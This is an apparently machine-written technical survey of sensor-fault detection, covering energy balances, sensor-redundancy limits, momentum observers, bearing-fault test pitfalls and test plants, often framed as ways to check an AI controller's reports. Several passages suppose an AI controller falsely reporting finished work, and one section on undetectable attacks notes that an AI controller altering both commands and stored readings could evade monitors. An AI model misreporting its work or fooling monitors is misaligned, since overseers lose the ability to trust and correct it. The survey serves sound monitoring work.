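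The tank with running water shows what happens to the evidence of a sensor fault. Suppose the tank loses no heat, its meters start out correct, the flow is 0.5 kg/s, and the outlet setpoint is 35 °C. Then the outlet thermometer starts reading 4 °C too high. The display jumps to 39 °C, the controller reduces the heating, and the water cools until the display is back at 35 °C.

| | Correct thermometer | Thermometer 4 °C high | 4 °C high and colder inlet |
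| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inlet temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C | 16 °C |
| Outlet reading | 35 °C | 35 °C | 35 °C |
| True outlet temperature | 35 °C | 31 °C | 31 °C |
| Heater power | 31.4 kW | 23.0 kW | 31.4 kW |
| Power expected from the temperature readings | 31.4 kW | 31.4 kW | 39.7 kW |

The outlet reading is the same in all three cases, and when the inlet is colder, even the heater power looks normal. Only the energy balance shows the fault, as a gap of 8.4 kW, about five times its standard error. As before, the gap doesn't show that the thermometer is the cause.

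In *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer*, Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026) simulated the same effect in a device that makes hydrogen from water. Hydrogen production is proportional to the electric current, so the controller regulates the current. When they added an error of 2 A or −4 A to the current sensor, the reading returned to the setpoint but the true current did not. Their check compares the command with the current that command normally produces at the known supply voltage. It estimated both errors well, and subtracting the estimate brought the true current back to its target. An ageing device that needed a different command for the same current would presumably produce much the same result in this check as a faulty sensor.

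A check can also fail because its balance leaves out the faulty sensor. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, used simulated data from an air-conditioning system whose supply-air sensor was off by 2 or 4 °C. They first tried an energy balance for the chamber where outdoor air mixes with returning air. The biased sensor is downstream of that chamber, so its reading doesn't enter the balance, and the check scored between 0.33 and 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Models trained to predict each temperature from the other sensors scored at least 0.999, but for the 2 °C errors they ranked a healthy neighbouring sensor as most likely to be faulty. Data from a real building would also contain noise and drift that the simulation left out.

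The effect on energy use may also be small. In *Study on Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Central Air-Conditioning Systems Using Bayesian Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated an office whose supply-air sensor had a constant error. Correcting the error by calculation reduced the air-conditioning system's energy use by 3.72%, a difference that a change in the weather could hide. Some machines have no meter to measure the energy they use. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses the commanded power in its check because no sensor measures the power that the actuators deliver. On the water tank, a check that used commanded power would miss a heater that ignored its commands.

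A wrong reading does not always lead to a wrong outcome. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation in 20 rooms, where a controller increased the airflow when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. It compared this controller with an ideal one that used the true concentration. With eight times the normal sensor drift, the two controllers made different decisions 7% of the time, yet air quality, energy use and comfort stayed almost the same. However, carbon dioxide exceeded the limit 41% of the time under the ideal controller and 48% of the time with no control, so sensor errors could do little harm in this setup. The simulated drift was also random rather than a constant bias in one direction, so some of its effects probably cancelled out.

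### How many sensors can be wrong

Suppose up to s sensors may be wrong by any amount and nobody knows which ones. Fawzi and colleagues, and later Shoukry and Tabuada, worked out when the remaining sensors still determine the state of a linear plant. In Shoukry and Tabuada's *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), the condition is that the plant must stay observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

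When up to s sensors may be wrong, the readings are sure to identify the state only if the sensors left after removing any 2s would still be enough to determine it. Suppose four thermometers are in one well-mixed tank, and two read 60 °C while the other two read 56 °C. Either pair could be faulty, and because both explanations require two wrong sensors, the data don't favour either. In general, if two states differ only in the readings of 2s sensors, s of those sensors can agree with the first state and the other s with the second. With a fifth thermometer, removing any four still leaves one to give the temperature, and the majority is right as long as no more than two are wrong.

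A majority of correct sensors isn't always enough. Give the furnace a thermometer on each stream as well as the one behind the junction, and suppose they read 390, 410 and 405 °C. The average of the streams should equal the mixed temperature, so something is wrong. If only one thermometer is faulty, there are three possibilities:

| Faulty thermometer | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
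| Mixture | 390 °C | 410 °C | 400 °C |
| Stream 1 | 400 °C | 410 °C | 405 °C |
| Stream 2 | 390 °C | 420 °C | 405 °C |

Two of the three thermometers are correct, but the hotter stream could be at 410 or 420 °C. Removing any two thermometers leaves one equation for two unknown temperatures, so the condition fails for s = 1. Adding a second thermometer only to stream 1 would not be enough, because removing the thermometers on stream 2 and the mixture would leave no information about stream 2. Two thermometers on each stream and one on the mixture would satisfy the condition.

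Recovery is never possible once half or more of the sensors are wrong. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear plants can tolerate any smaller number of wrong sensors, such as three out of seven. The furnace with steady temperatures is an exception. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of faulty sensors doesn't change during the calculation and that the readings have no noise. Even small errors can matter a lot, as the example of the furnace with one thermometer showed.

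Finding the limit for a particular plant is hard. The direct method may have to test every subset of sensors, and 20 sensors have about a million subsets. Working out which sensors are wrong is also hard in general, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that may correct fewer errors.

The theorem allows wrong readings to take any values, which makes it too pessimistic for ordinary faults. A sensor that freezes or jumps to an impossible value can be identified from its own readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that knowledge about the state, such as that it cannot be negative, could narrow the possibilities. Tamhane and Mah used such knowledge to reject an explanation that required negative hydrogen flows.

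### Changes that no monitor can detect

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an adversary who can alter both the plant and its readings. They assume that the plant is linear and that the adversary knows its model and state completely. For some plants, certain harmful changes produce exactly the readings an unaltered plant could have produced from a different starting state. No monitor can detect these changes, because it would receive the same data in both cases.

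Monitors still differ in how much they can detect. A monitor that only compares readings taken at the same moment misses every attack that alters how the plant changes over time. One that also models those changes is much harder to evade. Adding test signals does not help further against this adversary, who can design an undetectable attack without knowing the signals.

A worn pump or a leaking valve would match such a pattern only by coincidence, so the theorem is little help in estimating how often ordinary faults escape detection. The theorem is more relevant to an intruder, or to an AI controller that can change both the commands and the stored readings, though neither is likely to have all the knowledge the proof assumes. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) adds a second detector to the usual one. Undetectable attacks remain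 possible, but they must meet an additional, demanding condition.

### Why voting fails when sensors share a cause

Voting among sensors works well when they fail independently. If each of three thermometers is wrong on 1% of days, at least two are wrong on the same day only about 0.03% of the time, so the majority is wrong less than one-thirtieth as often as a single thermometer.

If a tenth of these failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty calibration instrument, all three thermometers are wrong together on 0.1% of days. Independent failures add about 0.02%, so the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of days, four times as often as before. Five thermometers would reduce this only to about 0.10%, because the additional thermometers have the same weakness. The limit on recovery leads to the same conclusion, since a shared cause can make more than half the sensors wrong at once.

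The sensors' location can also be a shared cause of error. *Virtual calibration of a supply air temperature sensor* (2013) describes tests on rooftop air conditioners with gas heating. In heating mode, neither the manufacturer's single sensor nor a grid of several sensors could measure the true air temperature, because temperatures in the small chamber were uneven and strong thermal radiation from the heater affected the measurements. More sensors in the same chamber would be exposed to the same radiation.

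### Wear and safety margins

Some outcomes have no effect on any reading until it is too late. Take one furnace tube with a thermometer, and let its state consist of the oil temperature T and the thickness w of the metal wall. Heat thins the wall a little every month, but the thickness has no noticeable effect on the oil temperature. Then

H = (1, 0) and HA = (1, 0),

so the rank is 1 and the thickness is unobservable. An engineer can estimate the lost metal from past temperatures. But if the initial thickness or the assumed rate of wear is wrong, no later reading will correct the estimate. Someone has to measure the wall itself, which may require a shutdown.

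A safety margin is harder to observe because it concerns a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. A plant with a broken backup pump gives the same readings as one with a working backup pump until somebody needs the pump.

Feedback can also use up a system's spare capacity while the controlled quantity stays the same. Suppose the tank's heater can deliver at most 45 kW, and a growing heat leak has raised the power it needs from 31.4 to 42 kW. The outlet is still at 35 °C, but if the inlet water becomes 2 °C colder, the heater will need about 46 kW, more than it can deliver, and the outlet temperature will fall. Someone watching the power meter could have seen the spare capacity shrinking, but only if they knew the heater's limit.

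Nobody knows the limit for other margins. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 flights of a drone with undamaged propellers or with 10% or 15% of a blade missing. With 10% missing, the drone followed its course almost as well as with undamaged propellers, because the controller compensated. With 15% missing, it sometimes went out of control in demanding conditions, and with around 30% missing, it did so consistently.

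A system close to instability recovers slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Van Beers and colleagues measured this resemblance in drones' rotor speeds. A value from a drone with 10% damage exceeded one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 15% damage, it did so 76% of the time. The measure shows that stability has decreased compared with a healthy drone, but not how much more damage the drone can take or what caused the change. It could also miss the danger if the drone used for comparison was already close to instability.

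### What it costs to see more

Engineers can overcome some of these limits by adding sensors. A thermometer on each furnace tube makes both temperatures observable. A 2006 article in PharmTech, a trade magazine for drug manufacturers, recommends a separate monitoring system with its own sensor to catch a biased sensor inside a control loop, because drift usually doesn't show up on the control system's displays or alarms.

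Each new sensor has to be bought, calibrated and maintained, and it can raise false alarms. A temporary sensor avoids some of this, but somebody has to visit the site to use it. Chahine and Noura describe an earlier method for checking ventilation units, in which a technician takes measurements for 30 minutes with a portable airflow meter and thermometer. The method classified temperature readings in a real building with 99.57% accuracy.

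Deliberate test signals can sometimes replace a sensor. In the furnace with one thermometer, an operator could briefly send 60% of the oil through the first tube and 40% through the second. If the streams are at 390 and 410 °C, the mixture changes at first to

0.6 × 390 + 0.4 × 410 = 398 °C,

whereas two streams at 400 °C would leave it unchanged. The test works because the new split gives the thermometer a different equation. Merely adding a known signal to a linear plant would not, since its effect can be subtracted and the equations stay the same. The risk is that the hotter tube now gets less oil and heats up further, and the operator doesn't know beforehand which tube is hotter.

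Changing the setpoint to test a sensor can miss a constant bias. If the tank's thermometer reads 4 °C high, raising the setpoint by 5 °C raises both the reading and the true temperature by 5 °C, and the heater power increases by the expected amount. A test signal is more useful against an intruder who replays old readings, because the recording won't contain the plant's response to a signal the intruder didn't know about.

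Turning off feedback during a test can make a fault easier to detect, but it leaves disturbances uncorrected. In *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, Sun and Qin (2018) simulated a fault that shifted the controller's command to just beyond an alarm limit. Nearly half the faulty samples stayed within the limit while the controller was also reacting to random disturbances, but all of them crossed it with feedback off. They also warn that retuning a controller to make faults easier to detect can worsen its control, and that some faults may still never be fully detectable.

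Against common-cause failure, the usual remedy is to measure the same quantity by a different physical principle. Faulty calibration of the tank's thermometers doesn't affect its power and flow meters, from which an engineer can calculate the outlet temperature:

T = 20 + P / (0.5 × 4.18).

With the meter errors assumed earlier, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 °C, close to the thermometer's 0.5 °C, and would reveal the four-degree bias. But the formula assumes that no heat escapes. If 2 kW leaks out through a second pipe, the estimate is almost 1 °C too high, and the engineer needs another measurement to explain why the two methods disagree. The formula also uses the inlet temperature, so a calibration error in the inlet thermometer would carry over into the estimate.

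## Bench studies of motion, temperature, vibration and energy readings

A second sensor that works on a different physical principle can reveal a fault only if it responds to the right quantity soon enough. Laboratory tests are a good way to check this because the researchers know what really happened.

### Joint angles and tool position

Most robot arms measure their motion with encoders, which count fine marks on a ring as a shaft turns. The readings are precise and can arrive a thousand times a second. If an AI controller reports that it has turned the elbow by 40° but a working encoder shows no change, the report is false.

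A correct joint angle does not prove that the tool is in the right place, however. The robot's software calculates the tool's position from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. An error of 0.1° at the shoulder moves a tool 0.8 metres away by 1.4 mm. Many encoders also sit on the motor, and the gears between motor and arm twist slightly under load. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, simulated a stretched-out lightweight arm whose joints gave way like a spring with a stiffness of about 7,000 newtons per metre. A force of 35 newtons would push the end of that arm 5 mm aside even if the motors and their encoders stayed still. With a torque sensor in each joint, the software can correct for the twist:

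joint angle = motor angle − joint torque / joint stiffness.

This doesn't help if the tool is bent, the gripper has slipped on its mount or the robot's base has shifted.

An accelerometer on the tool responds to movement that the encoders miss, but it measures position poorly. Software has to add up acceleration to get speed, then add up speed to get distance, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds. The sensor also responds to gravity, and an uncorrected tilt of 1° looks like an acceleration of 0.17 m/s². Accelerometers are therefore better for detecting sudden events, such as a knock.

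External trackers use cameras or a laser to follow a marker or reflector on the tool, so they detect a bent arm or a shifted base. They lose the marker when the arm blocks the view. They also measure the marker's position, which may differ from the tip's, and someone still has to determine where the workpiece is.

### Contact force from the momentum observer

Whether the arm has touched or lifted anything is a question about force. Suppose a single joint with moment of inertia I turns at speed ω. Then

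I dω/dt = τₘ − τ_g + τ_ext,

where τₘ is the motor torque, τ_g the torque that gravity takes up and τ_ext the torque from whatever is touching the arm. In principle one could solve this for τ_ext, but that requires the acceleration. Calculating acceleration from encoder angles means differentiating twice, which greatly amplifies the noise.

The momentum observer needs only the speed. It compares the joint's momentum, p = Iω, with a predicted momentum p̂, and the residual r corrects the prediction:

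dp̂/dt = τₘ − τ_g + r

r = K (p − p̂)

Differentiating the second equation and inserting the first, together with the law of motion, gives

dr/dt = K (τ_ext − r).

The motor and gravity torques cancel, and the residual approaches the contact torque with a time constant of 1/K. Dividing the residual by the distance from the joint to the contact point gives the force at right angles to the arm. For a whole arm, the inertia changes with posture, so the software uses a matrix of inertias and adds terms for that change. The last equation then holds for each joint separately. Gear friction would look like contact, so the arm in the following tests used torque sensors behind the gears instead of motor torque.

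If the gain K is 50 per second, for example, the time constant is 20 milliseconds. With an alarm limit of 9 newton-metres (Nm), a sudden push of 20 Nm triggers the alarm after 12 milliseconds, and a steady push of 8 Nm never triggers it. A larger K would make detection faster. In simulations by Haddadin and colleagues, an almost immediate response needed a K of at least 500 per second, but sensor noise, delays and model errors limited K to between 25 and 75 on the real arm. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same conflict between fast detection and false alarms in robots that move one platform with several arms, and adds inertial sensors to resolve it.

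Haddadin and colleagues tested the observer in collisions. In one test, the arm hit the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise. Much of the delay came from the flexible joints, which pass the impact to the torque sensors late. In another test, a person struck the fourth segment of the moving arm with a hand, and the arm stopped in about 200 milliseconds. An alarm can therefore stop the arm from pushing further, but it comes too late to prevent a hard first impact.

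The residuals also showed where the hand had struck. A force on one segment can load only the joints between that segment and the base, so the alarm farthest from the base identifies the segment. Alarms occurred at joints 2 and 4 but not at joints 5 to 7, which correctly identified the fourth segment.

The observer can also weigh objects, which may be more useful for checking an AI controller's work. Haddadin and colleagues attached 2.4 kilograms to the arm without entering the weight in its software, and the observer correctly estimated a downward force of about 23.5 newtons. They also placed a 1-kilogram weight at six points along the tool, and the calculated positions were within 1.2 centimetres of the true ones. So if a robot reports that it has lifted a part, its joint readings can show whether it is carrying the part's weight. The collision limit would be too high for this check. A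 half-kilogram pot held 0.8 metres from the shoulder adds only about 4 Nm there, less than half of the researchers' 9 Nm limit for that joint. A payload check can use a lower limit because there is time to average many readings.

The observer doesn't identify the cause of a torque. If the software has the wrong weight for the gripper, the error looks like contact. A motor that delivers less torque than its current suggests can produce the same residual as a push from outside. De Luca's course slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, treat actuation faults and collisions together. The observer also misses forces that create no torque about any joint, such as a push straight along a fully stretched arm.

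A simpler version of the method monitors the arm's energy instead of its momentum. It misses more forces, because a force transfers no power to an arm that isn't moving. In a test by Haddadin and colleagues, it failed to detect strong forces on the arm at rest and a vertical force while the arm was moving horizontally.

### Force sensing in assembly work

A force sensor in the robot's wrist measures contact more directly. It contains strain gauges, thin conductors whose electrical resistance changes as the metal beneath them bends. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) tested such readings on three industrial jobs. In one, a policy that had learned from human demonstrations used camera images to guide a robot as it pushed a plug into an electric stove. In the other two, conventionally programmed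 robots drove screws into a battery housing and polished aluminium castings.

The researchers recorded force, position and speed 500 times a second and trained a neural network to reproduce the recordings of normal runs. The residual was the difference between the actual and reproduced signals. They then deliberately introduced failures in 140 runs. The scores below give the probability that a faulty stretch of data has a larger residual than a normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

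| Job | Failure | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug | No plug in the gripper | 0.99 |
| Plug | Plug misaligned | 0.98 |
| Plug | Stove not where the robot expected it | 0.78 |
| Screw | Hole blocked | 0.96 |
| Screw | Hole without a thread | 0.84 |
| Screw | No screw | 0.52 |
| Polishing | Person pushes the robot | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Surface rougher than normal | 0.27 |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 |

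The method found a missing plug almost every time but did no better than chance with a missing screw. One likely reason is that the plug robot's data included the distance between the gripper's fingers, which is smaller when they hold nothing. The screw robot's data had no such reading. In polishing, the normal force varied so much that it hid the effects of subtle failures. Scores far below 0.5 mean that the network rated the faulty data as more normal than the normal data.

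Detection was fast when it worked. With limits tuned to each failure, a misaligned plug triggered an alarm an average of 31 milliseconds after an operator marked the failure. But choosing one limit for everyday use was difficult, and small changes in the robot's starting position caused false alarms.

### Temperature: lag and placement

Thermometers are much slower than force sensors because the sensor itself has to warm up. Common types besides the platinum coil are thermocouples, in which two joined metals produce a small voltage that depends on temperature, and thermistors, whose resistance changes steeply with temperature. For all of them, a simple model of the lag is

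τ dTₛ/dt = T − Tₛ,

where T is the true temperature, Tₛ the sensor's temperature and τ its time constant. After a sudden change, the sensor covers 63% of the difference in one time constant and 95% in three.

If the true temperature rises steadily at a rate a, the difference L = T − Tₛ follows

dL/dt = a − L/τ.

It stops growing when L = aτ. For a sensor with a 20-second time constant on a ramp of 0.5 °C per second, this is

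0.5 × 20 = 10 °C.

The sensor reads 6.3 °C below the temperature of the contents after 20 seconds and 9.5 °C below it after a minute. If an AI controller stops heating when this sensor reads 60 °C, the contents are already at 70 °C.

Short events can almost disappear from a slow sensor's readings. If the temperature jumps by 50 °C for two seconds, the reading from a sensor with a 20-second time constant rises by less than 5 °C. This matters to chemists who grind powders together in a ball mill, where some mixtures suddenly ignite and react within moments. According to *Mechanically induced self-propagating reactions within the realm of mechanochemistry* (2026), measuring temperature or pressure during milling can prove that such a reaction has taken place. The review describes a temperature sensor for a planetary ball mill that takes a reading every 80 milliseconds and shows a spike at the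 moment of reaction. The slower sensor would flatten that spike however often the software read it.

Software can partly undo the lag by adding τ dTₛ/dt to the reading. This restores the missing 10 °C on the steady ramp, but it also amplifies noise. If readings one second apart each have a random error of 0.1 °C, the corrected temperature has an error of almost 3 °C. The correction also requires the right time constant, which increases if deposits build up on the sensor. Using a faster sensor is usually better than correcting a slow one. *Predicting the Stability of Geopolymer Activator Solutions for Optimised Synthesis* (2025) uses a laboratory calorimeter, an instrument for measuring heat, whose probe has a time constant of 2 seconds. The probe would lag by only 1 °C on the same ramp, and the study's model of the calorimeter includes the probe's response.

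Correcting a thermometer's readings doesn't help if the thermometer is in the wrong place. A sensor at the wall of a reactor may show a normal temperature while a hot spot develops in the middle. Adding more sensors in the same place may not help either, as with the rooftop air conditioners described earlier.

### Heat balances in reactors

A reactor's temperature also reveals little about how much of the chemical has reacted, because the controller holds the temperature constant. The amount of heating or cooling that this takes is more informative. For a reactor that absorbs heat, the balance is

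heat absorbed by the reaction = heat from the jacket − heat that warms the contents − heat lost,

where the jacket is a shell around the reactor through which hot liquid flows. An engineer can calculate the jacket's heat from its flow and temperature drop, as for the water tank.

*OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents that run a chemical process through faults, uses a simulated reactor of this type. It receives 100 kilomoles of isopropyl alcohol an hour, runs at about 63 °C and converts 70% of the alcohol into acetone. Suppose, for illustration, that the reaction absorbs 60 kilojoules per mole, that the feed arrives at the reactor's temperature and that no heat is lost. The jacket then has to supply

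70,000 mol/h × 60 kJ/mol ÷ 3,600 s/h ≈ 1,170 kW.

If the catalyst ages and only 60% of the alcohol reacts, the figure drops by 170 kW to 1,000 kW. A controller's report of "reactor at 63 °C" would be correct in both cases, and the thermometer would confirm it, but the 170 kW drop would show that the plant is making less acetone.

This works only if the measurements are accurate enough. If the jacket liquid cools by 10 °C and each of its two thermometers has a standard error of 0.5 °C, the temperature drop is uncertain by 7%. Adding a 2% error in the flow makes the jacket's heat uncertain by about 86 kW, so the fall in conversion is only two standard errors. Averaging over an hour would reduce the uncertainty only if these errors are random.

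Heat balances are especially useful for reactions that release heat, since these can run away. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) explains how this happens in a simulated ethylene oxide plant. If cooling fails, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, which speeds it up further until nobody can control it. Sensor lag hides part of the early rise. If the excess temperature doubles every 20 seconds, a sensor with a 20-second time constant shows only 59% of it. Cooling demand may give an earlier warning, because it rises with the heat released even while the temperature is still at its setpoint. According to the study, industrial plants typically measure temperature, pressure, level and sometimes flow, so an engineer may have to add a flow meter before calculating the balance.

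### Vibration and bearing faults

A vibration sensor is usually an accelerometer bolted to a machine's housing. To record a vibration, it has to take more than two readings per cycle. At 12,000 readings a second, it can therefore record vibrations only below 6,000 hertz (cycles per second), and a vibration at 7,000 hertz would falsely appear at 5,000 unless a filter removed it first. Software calculates a spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency. With one second of data, the spectrum can distinguish frequencies about 1 hertz apart.

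The vibration spectrum can show whether a machine is doing what its controller reports. A slightly unbalanced shaft that turns at 1,800 revolutions per minute vibrates at 30 hertz. If the controller reports that speed but the peak is at 25 hertz, the shaft is turning at only 1,500 revolutions per minute.

Damaged bearings produce frequencies of their own. In a ball bearing, the balls run between an inner ring on the shaft and an outer ring in the housing. Each time a ball rolls over a chip in a ring, it produces a small impact. If n balls of diameter d run on a circle of diameter D, and the shaft turns f times a second, the impact rates are

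outer ring: (n/2) f (1 − d/D)

inner ring: (n/2) f (1 + d/D)

for a bearing whose balls press straight outwards. With nine 8-millimetre balls on a 40-millimetre circle and a shaft speed of 30 turns a second, a chip in the outer ring causes 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 impacts a second, and one in the inner ring causes 4.5 × 30 × 1.2 = 162. Real values differ slightly because the balls also slip.

The peak at 108 hertz may be weak, since each impact makes the metal ring at several thousand hertz. Engineers therefore often calculate the envelope spectrum, which is the spectrum of the ringing's strength over time. This method requires the correct shaft speed. If the shaft turns 3% slower than assumed, the peak is about 3 hertz below where the software looks for it.

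In *Validation Of Smart Sensors For AI-Based Condition Monitoring In Industry*, Schneider and Lehmann tested a vibration sensor meant to find damaged valves in the ultrapure water supply of a chip factory. They first collected six terabytes of data in four weeks with high-precision instruments. In the laboratory, a shaker reproduced the recorded vibrations, and the cheaper sensor intended for the factory measured them again at frequencies up to 10 kilohertz. Comparing the two recordings shows whether the cheaper sensor preserves the relevant patterns, but not how many damaged valves the finished system would find.

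### Why bearing tests look better than they are

Many studies report near-perfect detection of bearing faults. The most widely used data come from Case Western Reserve University, which ran healthy and deliberately damaged bearings on a test rig at several speeds and loads. *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) warns that the university did not create these data for training and testing machine-learning models, and that careless use can give meaningless results.

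The main problem is that each combination of fault type and fault size comes from a single bearing. Researchers often train a model on recordings at some loads and test it at others, so the same bearings appear in both sets. Each bearing and its mounting have small peculiarities that affect the vibration. A model can learn to recognise each bearing and associate it with its fault, without learning how the fault itself changes the vibration.

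Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. They trained a neural network on just three recordings, one each of a bearing with a damaged inner ring, outer ring and ball, and tested it on two sets of recordings. They did this for 12 such groups of three recordings. The average score, on the same scale as in the robot tests, was 1.00 on the same bearings at other loads and 0.63 on bearings the network had not encountered. A lack of training data can't explain the difference, because both tests used the same trained network. However, the unfamiliar bearings also had faults of a different size, which may explain some of the drop.

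Data from Paderborn University gave similar results. With raw vibration as input, the score was 0.99 on repeat recordings of familiar bearings, 0.87 on familiar bearings in new operating conditions and 0.54 on new bearings. Using the envelope spectrum instead raised the score on new bearings to 0.77, perhaps because it emphasises the impacts and leaves out many of each bearing's peculiarities.

Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided their data at random, nine divided them by operating condition, and one didn't explain its method. All but one reported results of 97% or better. Such figures may be accurate for bearings the model was trained on, but a factory needs to find faults in newly installed bearings.

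With training data from more of the Case Western bearings, the best method scored 0.85 on new bearings. It used a conventional classifier and features based partly on the calculated fault frequencies. When set to detect 90% of outer-ring faults, it also gave false alarms on 42% of the recordings without one. If one bearing in a hundred has such a fault, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. A score of 0.85 is therefore far too low for automatic shutdowns, but the method could help technicians decide which machines to inspect first. Training on more bearings improved the results even when the total number of training samples stayed the same.

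### Motor current and power

A clamp around a motor's cable measures the current from its magnetic field, without a connection to the controller. The clamp responds within milliseconds, so it can reveal a lot about a machine's movements. *QuietPrint* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers worked out a 3D printer's starts, stops and changes of direction from its motor currents. *Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (2025) used 11 probes on an industrial printer that melts powder with a laser, and took 20,000 readings a second from each. It was meant to show that a spy could use these signals to steal the design of a printed object, but they can also be used to check what a machine made.

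Moore, Gatlin and colleagues (2017), in *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing*, used motor currents to detect sabotage on a desktop 3D printer. For each of four motors (two that move the print head sideways, one for height and one that feeds the plastic), they recorded the current during at least ten normal prints of a small block. Then they changed single commands in the print file and compared the new currents with the normal ones. The currents of the sideways motors revealed every inserted, deleted or reordered movement, with no false alarms on normal prints.

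The automatic test missed one change, in which the researchers replaced a command to move while feeding plastic with a command to make the same move without plastic. This left a gap in the block, but the three motors that position the head drew the same current as before. The pause was visible in the feed motor's current, but that current normally varied so much that the test did not flag it.

Even if all four currents matched perfectly, the print could still be faulty. A slipping belt or a blocked nozzle can spoil it with little effect on the current, because this type of motor's electronics regulate the current whether or not the motor moves its load. Moore and colleagues warn that their method assumes fixed commands. In a machine with feedback, the current also depends on sensor readings, so a check would have to record those too.

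Total energy is a weaker check than the shape of the trace. Heredia, Kolvig-Raun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Program Performance with Power Consumption–Driven Metrics in Lightweight Industrial Robots*, had a robot arm load a 2.5-kilogram metal cylinder into a mock-up machine and take it out again. They compared four programs in ten runs each. One was sound, and another was similar except that it gripped the cylinder as weakly as possible and placed it carelessly. In the version with a 10-second wait, the weak-grip program failed in seven of its ten runs. But the successful runs used an average of 9,454 joules with the sound program and 9,452 with the weak-grip one, so this average did not distinguish the unreliable program from the sound one.

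Electronics and brakes used about 85% of the energy, and less than 2.5% became mechanical work. Lifting the cylinder by half a metre takes 12 joules, which is less than the difference in energy use between individual runs of the sound program.

The power trace over time was more useful. When the robot missed the cylinder or hit the machine, the trace differed from the average of the successful runs. On a scale where 1 means identical traces, the weak-grip program scored as low as 0.67, while the other three programs never fell below 0.97. Calculating this average, though, required knowing which runs had succeeded. The researchers caution that smaller changes in performance may not show up in the trace.

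Different actions can also draw the same power. A motor's mechanical power is torque times speed, so 2 Nm at 50 radians per second and 5 Nm at 20 radians per second are both 100 watts. Suppose a sharp cutting tool needs 2 joules to remove a cubic millimetre of steel and a blunt one needs 2.5. At 1 kilowatt, the sharp tool removes 500 cubic millimetres a second and the blunt one removes 400. If a controller reports that it cut to the full depth, a power reading can show that the tool wasn't spinning in air, but not whether it left a fifth of the metal behind.

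### Using two readings together

| Reading | What it shows | Typical delay | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion, with torque or force | Movement, contact and weight | Milliseconds | Bent or slipped tools; small changes in a force that normally varies |
| Temperature | Heat at the sensor and, with flows, the progress of a reaction | Seconds to minutes | Short spikes; hot spots elsewhere |
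| Vibration | Shaft speed, impacts and damaged bearings | About a second of recording | Slow changes; faults in bearings unlike those in the training data |
| Motor current and power | How hard a motor or heater is working | Milliseconds | What the work achieved |

Combining motion and current readings can settle some of these doubts. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) uses a momentum observer to combine them in the fingers of a robot hand. The software registers contact when a finger is almost stationary and the torque on it is high. It requires both conditions because a finger may be stationary after finishing its movement, and something pushing a moving finger may also cause high torque.

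A similar problem arises when an AI controller drives a screw and reports that it is tight. Suppose the screw advances 1 millimetre per turn and has to go 12 millimetres deep. An encoder on the screwdriver would show 12 turns for a tight screw, but also for a stripped thread or no screw at all. The motor's current would rise sharply at the end for a tight screw, but also for one that jammed at an angle after three turns. If the current rises just as the encoder reaches 12 turns, the screw has gone in to its full depth and met resistance there. A rise after three turns means a jam, and 12 turns without a rise mean a stripped thread or a missing screw, the failure that the force readings of Grambow and colleagues could not distinguish from normal work.

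## Test plants with faults and attacks introduced on purpose

A whole plant can go wrong in many more ways than a single bearing or robot arm, and its controllers react to each fault as it develops. Researchers cause faults themselves, in a simulator or a small working plant, to find out which ones a check catches. They record when each fault starts and ends so they can score every alarm against those times.

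### The Tennessee Eastman plant

The best-known simulated plant for such tests is the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993 as a disguised version of a real process. Four gases react to form two liquid products. Other equipment purifies the products, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor. The simulator provides 41 measurements, 22 of quantities such as pressure, temperature, level and flow, and 19 of chemical composition. Most fault-detection studies add 11 valve positions, for 52 signals in all.

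The simulator has 20 built-in faults. Some are sudden, such as the loss of a feed. Others make a feed's temperature fluctuate, let the speed of the reaction drift or cause a valve to stick. The standard statistical check uses principal component analysis to learn how the signals normally vary together, and it raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. It finds the loss of a feed easily. It can also find fault 4, a sudden warming of the reactor's cooling water, although feedback soon brings the reactor temperature back to its setpoint. After that, only the cooling valve still shows the fault, because it stays further open than before.

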